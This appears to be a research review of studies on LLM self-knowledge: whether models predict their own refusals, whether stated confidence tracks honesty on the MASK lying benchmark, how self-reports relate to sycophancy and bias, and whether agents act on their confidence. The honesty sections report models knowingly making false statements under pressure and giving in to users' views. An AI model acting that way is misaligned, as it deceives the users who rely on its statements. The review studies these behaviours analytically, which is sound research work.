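| Model | Correct predictions | d′ | Criterion |
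|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama had the fewest correct predictions despite a high d′, because it predicted refusal far too often. Without that bias, its d′ of 3.29 would give 95% correct predictions. Llama's figures are slightly inconsistent, since its error rates on requests it nearly always refused or nearly always answered imply a d′ of about 2.8, which is still higher than GPT-5.2's.

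The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed.

Four models are too few to show whether more capable models make better forecasts. A correlation across four models would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and two of these models come from the same developer. The newer Claude model had higher accuracy than the older one but not a higher d′.

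### What the confidence ratings add

The d′ values describe only the predictions. The next table covers the confidence ratings. Its last two columns are calculated from Gondil's other figures, and the AUROC compares only ratings of 5 with lower ones.

| Model | Calibration error | Predictions rated 5 | Correct when rated 5 | Correct when rated lower | AUROC for correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
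| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.017 | 85% | 98.3% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.048 | 65% | 96.4% | 87% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.095 | 87% | 89.8% | 83% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.216 | 79% | 76.3% | 94% | 0.41 |

Gondil does not explain how a rating from 1 to 5 becomes a probability, but the calibration errors closely match what we get by treating 5 as 100% and 4 as 80%. Sonnet 4.5's ratings are close to correct on that reading. An operator who trusted only the predictions it rated 5 would cover 85% of requests and be right on 98.3% of those.

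The same policy would backfire with Llama, which predicted fairly well which requests it would refuse but was least accurate when most confident. GPT-5.2's confidence was nearly uninformative, with 80% of its errors rated 5. So confidence was clearly useful in two of the four models, both from Anthropic.

### Requests a model sometimes refuses

Predictions were much worse on requests that a model refused only some of the time. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 on requests it nearly always answered and 0.51 on those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. Across the four models, d′ ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 on mixed cases and from 1.5 to 2.8 on clear ones.

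Some of this drop is unavoidable. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time, a yes-or-no prediction can be right at most 70% of the time. The best prediction is that the model will refuse, with 70% confidence.

Most of Gondil's requests had only three versions, so refusal rates were almost always 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. For requests that a model refused in some versions but not others, always predicting each request's more common outcome would therefore be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well as that, scoring 66% and 69%, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% and 79%. Three versions also can't produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so finding almost no requests in that range is little evidence for Gondil's interpretation that models are rarely split almost evenly between refusing and complying.

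Repeating each request more times reveals more inconsistency. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one type of response (refusal, partial help or full compliance), though some of these differences were errors by the model that graded the replies. At the highest temperature, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched its usual response to that request only 90.3% of the time, so always predicting the usual response would be wrong about one time in ten.

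### Recognising harm may be enough

A model could predict its refusals well without having any information about itself. It would only need to classify a request as harmful and have learned that AI assistants usually refuse such requests.

Gondil's figures allow a rough test of this. The study reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. Suppose Sonnet 4 had those rates, refused everything at level 5 and answered everything at levels 1 and 2. A rule that predicted refusal only at levels 4 and 5 would then be right about 93% of the time, the same accuracy as Sonnet 4's predictions of its own behaviour. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results favours the rule, but the cut-off is the only information about Sonnet 4 that the rule uses.

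The rule and the model made different mistakes, though. Sonnet 4 got about 27 borderline requests wrong, while the rule got one wrong. Among level 4 ("likely harmful") requests, Sonnet 4 got about 31 wrong and the rule got 64 or 65 wrong. So Sonnet 4 could partly tell which level 4 requests it would refuse. This might be self-knowledge, but requests at the same level differ in topic and severity, so a finer harm rating might predict its refusals equally well.

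A better test would check whether a model's predictions and confidence still track refusal among requests that it rated equally harmful. The data for this test already exist, because each model rated the harm of every request. Gondil didn't run it, and reports only that the harm rating was the best predictor of errors, with a correlation of 0.27.

The most informative requests would be harmful ones that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, because predicting refusal from harm alone fails for both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the internal activity of three small models also differs in such cases. For harmful requests that the models went on to answer, activity at the end of the user's message resembled that for harmful requests they refused. A few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the message,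 it resembled that for harmless requests they answered.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity while asking them whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activity in the "harmfulness" direction made the models say yes, while pushing it in the "refusal" direction tended to make them say no, as if they were declining. Judging harm and deciding to refuse are therefore partly separate processes in these models, so a model that predicts its own refusals only from its judgment of harm will sometimes be wrong.

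### Predictions by another model

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to have a second model make the same predictions. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced this design, often called cross-prediction:

1. Record how model A behaves on many prompts.
2. Train A to predict its own behaviour from those records.
3. Train model B to predict A's behaviour from the same records.
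4. Compare their predictions on new prompts.

If A does better, it may have information about itself that the records do not contain. Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. But there was no advantage on a test of sycophancy, where the two accuracies were 74.5% and 76.5%. Sycophancy is closer to refusal than most of the small details of output they asked about, so the general advantage may not extend to refusal.

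The choice of model B matters. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an earlier result in which similarity between models largely explained why a model seemed to have special knowledge of itself. For Sonnet 4.5, a fair choice would be another Claude model that had been given a sample of Sonnet 4.5's refusals.

Newer studies mostly find that models have no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their behaviour, and trained them to answer such questions better. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama could, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show a self-prediction advantage on one task. The benchmark mixes harmful requests with mathematics, coding and questions about social bias.

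Zeng and colleagues also subtract the score of a baseline that ignores the individual prompt. If a model's behaviour changes on only 5% of prompts, always predicting "no change" is 95% accurate. The same correction would make Gondil's accuracies less impressive, since always predicting compliance would be right for about 74% of the requests given to Sonnet 4.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the results of experiments that edited real users' prompts. Models trained on another model's results predicted as well as those trained on their own. *Strangers to Themselves* found that asking a model what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted its behaviour about as well (correlation 0.28) as asking it about itself (0.24). Asking about the model itself mainly made the answer more flattering. A similar bias could explain why Sonnet 4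 and Llama predicted more refusals than they made, though Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predicted slightly fewer.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from a model having access to its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length before answering. Explaining an answer already given is a different task from forecasting a refusal, so the two sets of findings need not conflict.

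A model can also predict its own behaviour well by picking up cues in the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their internal states, and found that simple classifiers using only the words of the input did as well as the models. Studies of refusal need the same comparison, because wording alone can partly predict how a model responds. Larsen used features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms to predict which requests would produce unstable responses, with an AUROC of 0.73.

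Even clear evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do would not establish why. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have this advantage and attributes it to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but does not treat it as evidence that they are aware of their own processing.

None of these comparisons isolates refusal of harmful requests, so nobody has yet shown that a model's confidence in its forecast adds information that another model couldn't infer from the request. Sonnet 4.5 is the best candidate for such a test, but it made only about 39 wrong predictions. Comparing its confidence among equally harmful requests would require many more mixed cases.

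### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Lower stated confidence can go with more abstention. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable stated lower confidence, and chose "I don't know" more often, than models trained on those of someone who feels capable. Whether findings about abstention apply to safety refusal depends partly on how similar the two are inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compared them using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask how to find a fictional person's phone number, which nobody could answer, and another how to find a real person's, which would invade their privacy. The other two are controls that keep nearly the same wording but ask for something the model can properly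 provide.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus a version of each further trained in both kinds of refusal. They kept only the prompt sets in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls.

For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the models' average internal activity on the controls from their average activity on the refused prompts. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on a common one, but this follows mathematically from the cosine, so it isn't separate evidence.

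They then trained simple classifiers to tell refused prompts from controls using the internal activity. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on knowledge refusals | Accuracy on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals | 80–86% | 82–86% |

Classifiers trained on safety refusals worked almost equally well on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals did barely better than guessing on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that models first commit to refusing and then specify why. In the last layers, knowledge refusals moved towards words such as "presently", and safety refusals towards words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either refusal direction to the models' activity generally made them refuse more of the control prompts, though the effect was much stronger in Llama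 than in Gemma.

Their training results also show some overlap between declining questions and refusing harmful requests. Safety training raised the share of trivia questions that models declined by 15 to 30 percentage points, and training to decline unanswerable questions raised refusal of harmful requests by 10 to 13 points. These changes are more informative than the refusal rates, because rates for the same model can differ widely between studies. Son and colleagues found that the original Llama 3 8B refused 21% of requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 96% for the same model on requests from that set.

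Findings about abstention therefore apply only partly to safety refusal. A model with a strong general tendency to decline may well abstain more and refuse more harmful requests, so average confidence could be related to both when comparing models. But within a model, low confidence is a reason to abstain, not to think a request is harmful. The weak transfer from knowledge refusals to safety refusals also suggests that signs of ignorance do little to predict which harmful requests a model will refuse.

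Son and colleagues did not ask models for their confidence, and their selection excluded the borderline requests where it might matter most. A direct test could ask models how likely they are to know the answer to each of many borderline requests, without asking for the answer itself. If models refused more often when their stated confidence was lower, even among equally harmful requests, some apparent safety refusals would be abstentions due to low confidence.

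## Does confidence predict honesty?

A model can know the truth and still say something false, even when no user is arguing with it. Tests of factual accuracy such as TruthfulQA don't detect this. To measure honesty, researchers have to find out what a model believes and then check whether its statements contradict that belief.

### How MASK separates lying from error

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does this. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Whether models have beliefs is disputed, so the paper treats an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing pushes it to answer differently.

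Each of the 1,500 examples concerns one checkable fact. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, describes one about whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.

1. Give the model a prompt, written by a person, in which a false statement would serve some purpose. The model might have to draft a press statement or a grant proposal. The prompts never claim that new evidence has appeared, since that could honestly change the model's mind.
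2. Ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, ask two related questions as well. If the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief.
3. Have another model work out which position each reply takes, and mark vague replies as evasive.
4. Compare the statement made under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

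A model that believes the Great Wall of China was mainly symbolic, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

The automated scoring is good but imperfect. It matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether its statements had been truthful. Its answers agreed with the scoring in 83.6% of cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. GPT-4o lied roughly twice as often as it was honest, so always saying it had lied would have given about 67% agreement.

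### Knowledge and lying in the models of 2025

Across 27 models from five families, models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a Spearman correlation of 87.3%) but lower honesty scores (−59.9%). The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model did not lie, so evasions and missing beliefs count towards it. The table gives results for six models. Its last column, calculated from the others, covers only the examples on which a model either lied or was plainly honest.

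| Model | Accurate beliefs | Lied | Plainly honest | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6% | 21.5% | 27.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.0% | 49.2% | 23.2% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 63.0% | 14.2% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 44.5% | 21.8% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 36% |

Some of the link between knowledge and lying comes from the scoring. If a model has no stable belief about a fact, it can't be accurate or lie about it. The smallest Qwen model evaded or had no belief on 69% of examples, which helped its honesty score. When Ren and colleagues left out examples without a belief, the correlation between compute and honesty weakened but stayed negative. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed leaving out evasions too, so that only lies and honest answers are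 compared. Across the 32 models with published scores, accuracy correlates with the share of lies at 0.70 under the original scoring and 0.54 under the reader's version. So the more knowledgeable models of 2025 did lie more, but the original scoring exaggerated how much.

Knowledge also doesn't explain some large differences in honesty. Grok 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by ten percentage points in accuracy, but lies made up 82% of Grok's clear cases and 36% of Claude's. Adding a one-sentence instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 points, and that sentence can't have changed the model's knowledge.

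Newer scores suggest that developers can train for honesty fairly directly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced lying. The top score on the leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, was 96.3% in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% when it reasoned before answering, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a few months earlier, scored 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

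Other figures are hard to compare because the scoring has changed. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but it uses a modified version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play as lying. That change is reasonable, since obvious role-play doesn't deceive anyone, but the drop may be due as much to the new definition as to the models.

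The correlation of −59.9% therefore describes the models of early 2025 and does not show that today's more capable models lie more. Scores near the maximum also vary little, so there is little for confidence to predict.

### Why confidence in a belief need not predict a lie

A model's stated confidence is its estimate of how likely its belief is to be true, but honesty depends on whether it says what it believes. A model playing a zoo's publicist may advertise mammoths even when it is 99% sure the zoo has none. High confidence may even make lying more likely, because a model can't lie about something if it has no settled belief about it.

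The three explanations of stated confidence lead to different expectations about honesty. The more capable models of 2025 lied more, so if ability drives both confidence and lying, the more confident models should have lied more too, although average confidence follows ability only loosely. If confidence reflects commitment to an answer, it might predict how firmly a model holds that answer against an argument but not whether the model is honest, since a model can stay fully committed to a belief while stating the opposite. If confidence reflects response style, a model trained to sound cautious might both state lower confidence and avoid making the false claim.

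Stated confidence can serve as a measure of belief only if the model gives it in a neutral conversation. If a researcher asks while the model is playing the publicist, it may lie about its confidence too, and claim to be 100% sure that the mammoths are there.

MASK's rule for identifying beliefs could create a link between confidence and lying, because it records a belief only when three neutral answers agree. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time to a yes-or-no question about the Great Wall, and 70% of the time to one about a poverty rate. All three answers will agree 86% of the time on the Great Wall and 37% of the time on the poverty rate. If pressure makes the model contradict half of its recorded beliefs on each question, researchers will count lies on 43% of trials about the Great Wall but only 18.5% of trials about the poverty rate. The model would seem more dishonest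 where it was more certain, even though it contradicted the same share of its recorded beliefs on both questions.

Chance has the opposite effect. If a researcher asked the same model again without any pressure, its new answer would contradict the recorded belief 5% of the time on the Great Wall and 33% of the time on the poverty rate. Some of those contradictions would look like lies if they occurred under pressure. MASK's two related questions reduce this error but can't remove it. An experiment on lying therefore needs a control in which the researcher asks again without pressure, just as an experiment on pushback does.

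### From personality questionnaires to specific intentions

Two studies by overlapping teams tested whether models' self-reports about things other than confidence predict their behaviour, including behaviour the researchers called honesty.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve chat models two questionnaires designed for people, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation. The models then did tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

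This shows that personality scores don't mean the same thing in models as in humans. The scores could still predict behaviour if they were linked to it in the same direction in every model, but the links varied between model families. Han and colleagues found stronger evidence against the questionnaires when they assigned characters to models. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness, but changed their sycophancy only slightly and inconsistently.

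A different kind of self-report looked more promising in MASK. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued them. Ten outcomes were honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with its cash, and ten were dishonest, such as hiding a product defect from a client. Models that placed more value on honest acts lied less. The correlation was −51.9% with examples where the model held no belief included, and stronger with them excluded. Ren and colleagues did not control for ability, but the result suggests that questions about honesty may predict lying better than questions about broad traits.

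Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific questions predict behaviour better in eleven models. They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The models rated statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that following "a calibrated-confidence strategy" would be a sensible choice for them on the coming questions. The Big Five questionnaire again predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking tasks.

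The table gives the average correlation between the specific self-reports and behaviour within a model. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour with the questionnaire in the conversation matched its behaviour without it, under the same settings.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
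| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

### Common cause or priming?

A model's self-reports and behaviour can agree for two reasons. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a common cause. Or the questionnaire may prime the model, because the model's answers stay in the conversation and act as a weak instruction. Moving the behavioural task to a new conversation removes the priming but not the common cause.

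Sycophancy fits the priming explanation well. The models answered 52 moral dilemmas, then saw each one again with a user's opinion that contradicted their answer. With no questionnaire beforehand, they switched to the user's view 55% of the time. They switched 43% of the time after a questionnaire about deferring to the user when uncertain, and almost never after one about using independent judgement. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither strategy, reduced switching to 17%. A developer who tested a model straight after asking about its intentions could badly underestimate how often it would give in to users.

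The result also suggests a possible problem for research on confidence. If a general personality questionnaire can change how often a model gives in, asking a model for its confidence might do the same.

The implicit bias test gives the strongest evidence that self-reports and behaviour have a common cause. The models assigned words to social groups almost identically whether or not they answered a questionnaire first. Their self-reports favoured unbiased sorting, but their associations were stereotyped, which explains the negative correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changed what the models say about bias more than it changed their associations.

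Honesty seems to fit the common-cause explanation too, since most of its correlation remained in separate conversations, but the +0.53 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Three models had correlations of 0.86 or more, while seven had 0.15 or less. The way the researchers combined two strategies, giving calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, is a bigger problem. Each strategy had its own behavioural measure, but the behavioural task in the separate conversations mentioned neither strategy, so the same behaviour seems to have counted towards both.

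Suppose a model rates the calibrated strategy 6 out of 7 and the stable strategy 4, and its behaviour scores about 0.8 on the calibration measure and 0.6 on the stability measure. Pooling repeated runs for both strategies would give a correlation close to +1. If the two behavioural scales happened to give 0.6 for calibration and 0.8 for stability instead, the correlation would be close to −1. Neither result would show that the model behaves more honestly when it reports a better attitude to honesty. The study's plots do show two separate clusters, one for each strategy. Comparing strategies makes more sense for sycophancy and implicit bias, where the strategies are opposites on one scale.

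When Kocielnik and colleagues looked at differences between the two strategies within matched conditions, the honesty correlation in the same conversation became −0.37. They argue that this reversal has no clear meaning because the strategies are not opposites, and they provisionally classify honesty as a case of a common cause. But the same objection applies to the original correlation. Comparing models doesn't support the result either, since models with a better average attitude were not reliably more honest.

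### When confidence is part of the honesty score

In both questionnaire studies, models answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence, then saw their answers again and gave a second rating. The researchers scored "honesty" by how well the first rating matched accuracy and how little the rating changed, not by whether the model lied. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer both times would get a perfect consistency score, even if half its answers were wrong.

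A badly calibrated model may still be sincere, because the confidence it states may be the best estimate it has, just as a person can be sincerely overconfident. A well-calibrated model may also lie if given a reason to. Calling calibration "epistemic honesty" still has some justification, because a model that overstates its certainty misleads its users.

Four invented models show how far the measures can diverge. Strong and Weak are perfectly calibrated, with 95% confidence in facts they know fairly well and 50% in those they are unsure of. Strong knows 80 of 100 facts and Weak knows 40. Strong Liar has the same knowledge and confidence as Strong but usually lies under pressure. Weak Boaster knows as much as Weak but always states 95% confidence because it can't tell which facts it knows.

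| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Lies under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Weak | 68% | 68% | 0 | 0.17 | 10% |
| Strong Liar | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0.09 | 60% |
| Weak Boaster | 68% | 95% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 10% |

Strong and Weak report their uncertainty equally well and lie equally often, but Weak's Brier score is nearly twice as bad. A researcher who used the Brier score to measure honesty would wrongly conclude that Strong, the more confident of the two, was more honest, when it only knew more. *Safetywashing* had already found that the score correlates very strongly with accuracy across models.

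Using calibration error instead would give Strong and Weak the same score, but Strong Liar would still get a perfect one. Confidence would also remain part of the outcome. Weak and Weak Boaster differ only in the confidence they state, and that difference changes both their calibration error and their Brier score. A correlation between confidence and either score therefore comes partly from how the score is calculated, even when neither model's willingness to lie has changed.

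Controlling for accuracy removes Strong's advantage over Weak, but it can't solve this problem because a researcher would still be using confidence to predict a score made from the same confidence ratings. The outcome has to be something a researcher can measure without asking the model for its confidence, such as whether a statement it makes under pressure contradicts its belief.

### What a clean test would need

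MASK has nearly everything needed to test whether confidence predicts honesty, but Ren and colleagues did not collect stated confidence. A researcher could add it by asking the model for a probability with each neutral answer, in a separate conversation from the one with pressure. Asking the neutral question 20 or more times would show how likely the model is to be right about each fact and how stable its belief is. Repeating the pressure prompt would show how often the model lies, rather than giving a single outcome.

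The test would then compare facts that a model is equally likely to get right. If it knows two facts equally well but states 95% confidence in one and 75% in the other, does it lie about them equally often? A regression could test this across many facts, controlling for the chance of being right and the stability of the belief. Evasions should be a separate outcome, since a model that dodges a question has neither told the truth nor lied. The researcher should also subtract the contradictions that occur when the model answers again without pressure.

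Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of responses. Excluding these would leave about 700 of the 1,000 public examples, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.11 within one model. But a model that lies in 2% of the remaining examples would supply only 14 lies, so the test would work better with models that lie fairly often or with prompts that apply more pressure.

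In 27% of MASK's private set, the prompt tells the model the relevant fact and then encourages it to give the user a false account. These examples are especially useful for comparing models because every model is given the fact, so differences in what they learned in training can't explain which ones lie. A researcher could take each model's average confidence on unrelated questions, adjust it for accuracy on those questions, and test whether it predicts lying on these examples. The analysis would also need a score for general capability, because a stronger model may be better at following the prompt's hints that it should deceive the user.

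## Do models act on the confidence they state?

Agents built on language models accept tasks, spend money and call tools, and a wrong choice can cost more than doing nothing. Stated confidence helps an operator predict these choices only if the model acts on it. Suppose a job brings a gain g if it succeeds and a loss l if it fails, and declining it costs nothing. If the probability of success is p, accepting brings pg − (1 − p)l on average, which is positive when

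p > l / (g + l).

A repair job that earns $100 if it works and costs $300 if it doesn't is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above 300 / 400 = 75%. A model with a 60% chance of success should decline, because accepting would lose $60 on average. Three hypothetical models with that 60% chance all accept the job.

| Model | Stated confidence | Loss it has in mind | Threshold that follows | Why it accepts |
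|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $300 | 75% | Its estimate is too high |
| B | 60% | $300 | 75% | It ignores a good estimate |
| C | 60% | $100 | 50% | It assumes different stakes |

The operator sees the same mistake from A, B and C, but the remedies differ. A needs better calibration, B needs to learn to act on its confidence estimate, and C only needs to be told how bad a failure would be.

### Contracts for coding work

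*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is a study led from the research organisation RAND. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks. The models made these estimates and attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chances.

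Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most were better than chance at predicting which ones. More capable Llama and GPT models were generally no better on either measure. More capable Claude models were better on both, but most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at predicting which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC.

The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in a row as contracts, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. Accepting a contract was therefore profitable on average only if the model had more than a 50% chance of solving the task. The researchers drew equally from tasks that all the models had solved and tasks that all had failed, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn $0.50 per contract offered. Models could see how their earlier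 contracts had turned out.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made about zero profit. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much more money with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. After nine contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

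The successful learners improved mostly by becoming more selective, since their AUROC rose only slightly. Suppose a model that used to accept every task starts accepting only 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it can't. Its profit rises from $0 to 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract, even if its confidence ranks the tasks no better than before.

Barkan and colleagues also looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts each model accepted from those it declined, letting the threshold change with the model's running profit. Nearly all of each model's decisions fitted such a threshold, so the models' main problem was bad confidence estimates, as with model A.

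The thresholds were high enough to imply risk aversion. A model with a threshold of 80% treats losing a dollar as four times as important as gaining one. But the prompt told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to be more careful after failures, so some of this caution may just come from following the prompt.

This experiment is unusually good evidence that stated confidence predicts behaviour beyond ability. Half of the tasks were ones that every model had failed, so ability could hardly have varied on them. If 95% of all decisions fitted the threshold, at least 90% of the decisions on the failed tasks did too. The result also fits Kumaran's view that stated confidence reflects commitment more than correctness.

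There are two reasons for caution. Models gave the percentage and the decision in the same reply, so writing the number may have influenced the choice. Also, a model that accepts nearly every contract will fit a low threshold whatever confidence it states. This second problem doesn't apply to Sonnet 3.5 on the later contracts, about half of which it declined.

### Confidence during a long task

Models might judge their chances better once they have started a task. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten models on 499 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after every call.

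All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, as they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

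Even a high AUROC here may only show that a model can recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified for a predictor that used only task features fixed before the agent started. Some systems that monitor the agent throughout its run do no better.

Comparing several runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with a small Qwen2.5 agent that completed about 20% of its simulated household tasks. The agent's confidence reflected little of how its current attempt was going. It separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.88 across tasks, but only 0.65 across runs of the same task, where the number of steps taken so far scored 0.75.

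### Ratings of effort and ability

Other self-ratings may predict a model's failures better than its stated confidence does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected several kinds of self-rating on 38 tasks in areas such as coding, science and translation. Ratings of effort were usually the best predictor of failure when a task needed several steps of reasoning. Ratings of ability and confidence did better on tasks that mainly involved recalling facts.

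Adding effort ratings to confidence ratings improved predictions of failure most for open models such as Qwen and Llama. For GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, effort ratings added little on standard tasks but more on hard ones. They still helped predict failure after the researchers controlled for an outside rating of difficulty, but that rating was the same for every model, so it couldn't fully account for each model's own chance of success.

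The models gave those ratings after answering. In a separate test on hard tasks, models first considered their confidence, effort or ability and could then decline to answer. The table shows the percentage correct among the questions they answered.

| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered confidence | Considered effort | Considered all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
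| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Claude gained clearly more from considering effort than from considering confidence, while GPT gained about the same from either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also used F1 scores to measure how well models chose which questions to decline. These scores are less useful here, because Claude would have scored higher by declining every question than it did in any of its actual results.

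Gemini's accuracy barely changed, although the ratings it gave beforehand helped predict which questions it would get right. Like model B, it may not have used those ratings to decide which questions to answer. Or it may have treated a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, in which case the loss is zero and it makes sense to answer every question.

### Bets against stated beliefs

A more direct test is to ask a model for a probability, then see whether it will bet on it. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three smaller open models, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A separate prompt gave each model the market's probability and $100 to bet with.

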